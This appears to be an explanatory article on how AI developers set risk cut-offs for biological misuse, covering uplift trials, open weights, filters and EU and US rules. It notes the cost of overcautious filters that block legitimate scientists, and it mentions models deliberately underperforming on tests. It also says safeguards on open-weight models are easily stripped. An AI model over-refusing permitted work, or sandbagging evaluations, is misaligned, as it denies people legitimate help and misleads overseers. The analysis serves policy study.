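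A developer that counts only its own losses will be less cautious than the public might want. It pays for the safeguards, but most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on other people. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of a harm of 20, its cut-off would rise from 5 to 50 percent. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to have a say in the cut-off.

These inputs are all hard to estimate. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world. Goemans and colleagues prefer to define acceptable risk in words, because a number would suggest more rigour than the methods can support. But a developer that adds safeguards at one level of doubt and not at another already uses a cut-off. Writing down a rough range would at least show whether more testing could change the decision.

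### Waiting for better evidence

Even a trial that could change the decision may finish too late. Luca Righetti, writing for METR after he helped run Active Site's trial, proposed separate trials about twice a year. Developers would keep using question sets and other fast tests for each release, and the trials would show how much those tests reveal about what people can actually do. If demand for evidence became constant, researchers could keep recruiting participants and give them each new model as it came out.

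The proposal is practical, but it would take time to become useful. With two trials a year, researchers would have only four results after two years, which is very few for estimating how well a test score predicts uplift.

Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. In the earlier outbreak example, where the risk adds 400 expected deaths a year, tolerating it for six months would mean 200 more expected deaths.

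Reversing a release also can't undo everything. An attacker keeps any instructions the model has already given, and a thief who has copied the weights can ignore later safeguards. This is partly why Anthropic combined its filters with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which would slow a thief's copying and give staff more time to notice.

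A developer can't reverse the release of open weights. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in October 2026 that her team had found removing the safeguards from such models "pretty trivial and low-cost". The models' capabilities were also close to those of the leading closed models. A developer of open weights therefore can't rely on safeguards, the cheapest precaution, or correct a mistake after release. It needs its best evidence before release, or a margin large enough to cover years of improvement in tools and training methods.

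Safeguards take time to build. Righetti distinguishes between when a developer should start work on them and when they must be reliable, and suspects that recent biology filters took teams of engineers months. A developer that waited for a trial to prove the danger would have to release the model without safeguards or delay it. Starting early is worthwhile even if the first models don't need the safeguards, because the developer can find and fix faults in the safeguards while less is at stake.

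### Do stand-in tests justify restrictions?

Critics doubt that tests so far removed from an attack can justify restrictions on useful models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision on Opus 4. Epoch AI found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, so those tests do little to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

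Active Site's null result later gave the critics better evidence. The trial's participants could use Opus 4, so the result weakens the case that the model was dangerous in novices' hands, although it doesn't exclude a modest effect. But Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before the trial began, so its precaution could have been reasonable at the time even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

The restrictions also hinder scientists. Medical researchers and attackers may ask similar questions about a virus, and filters can't always tell them apart. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions, ten of them from would-be attackers. A filter that blocks 90 percent of the attackers' questions and 1 percent of the rest would stop nine dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If each blocked legitimate question delayed a scientist by ten minutes, scientists would lose nearly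 1,700 hours. The harm would be much greater if they gave up on useful projects.

Anthropic expected its filters to affect only a narrow range of use and to add moderate computing costs. It also allows exemptions for organisations whose legitimacy and security it has checked. Guerra favours this managed access over blanket bans, and notes that researchers already use similar arrangements for human genetic data. OpenAI follows the same approach with GPT-Rosalind-6, its biology model for approved laboratories. Such schemes should greatly reduce the burden on established laboratories, but may help students and independent researchers less, because they have no organisation to vouch for them.

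Developers also need to measure how often their safeguards block legitimate requests. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that safety tests should count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. Otherwise a model that refused every question about viruses would look perfectly safe, and nobody could compare the harm the safeguards prevent with the legitimate work they block.

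Supporters of precaution reply that waiting for proof could do far more harm. *Risky Business*, from the security non-profit NTI, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. The case for precaution is strongest when the safeguards affect few people and the developer can relax them later.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review them. If the justifications were inadequate, regulators could stop development even if the model had failed every dangerous test. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even if regulators didn't have this power. But Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of their rule would halt work on advanced models now. Defending that would require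 showing that the possible harm from continuing outweighs the very large losses from stopping, and test results alone can't show this.

### Legal requirements

European and American rules mostly leave the cut-off to developers, though European rules are more specific about the tests. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Companies can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must report the results to the EU's AI Office, normally before they put a model on the market.

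The code addresses several weak points in the inability argument. Testers must try to match the effort that realistic attackers would put into drawing out a model's ability, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Developers must define levels of risk in advance and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Developers still choose what level of risk is acceptable, but they must justify their choice.

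California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't require any particular test or a controlled trial. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans.
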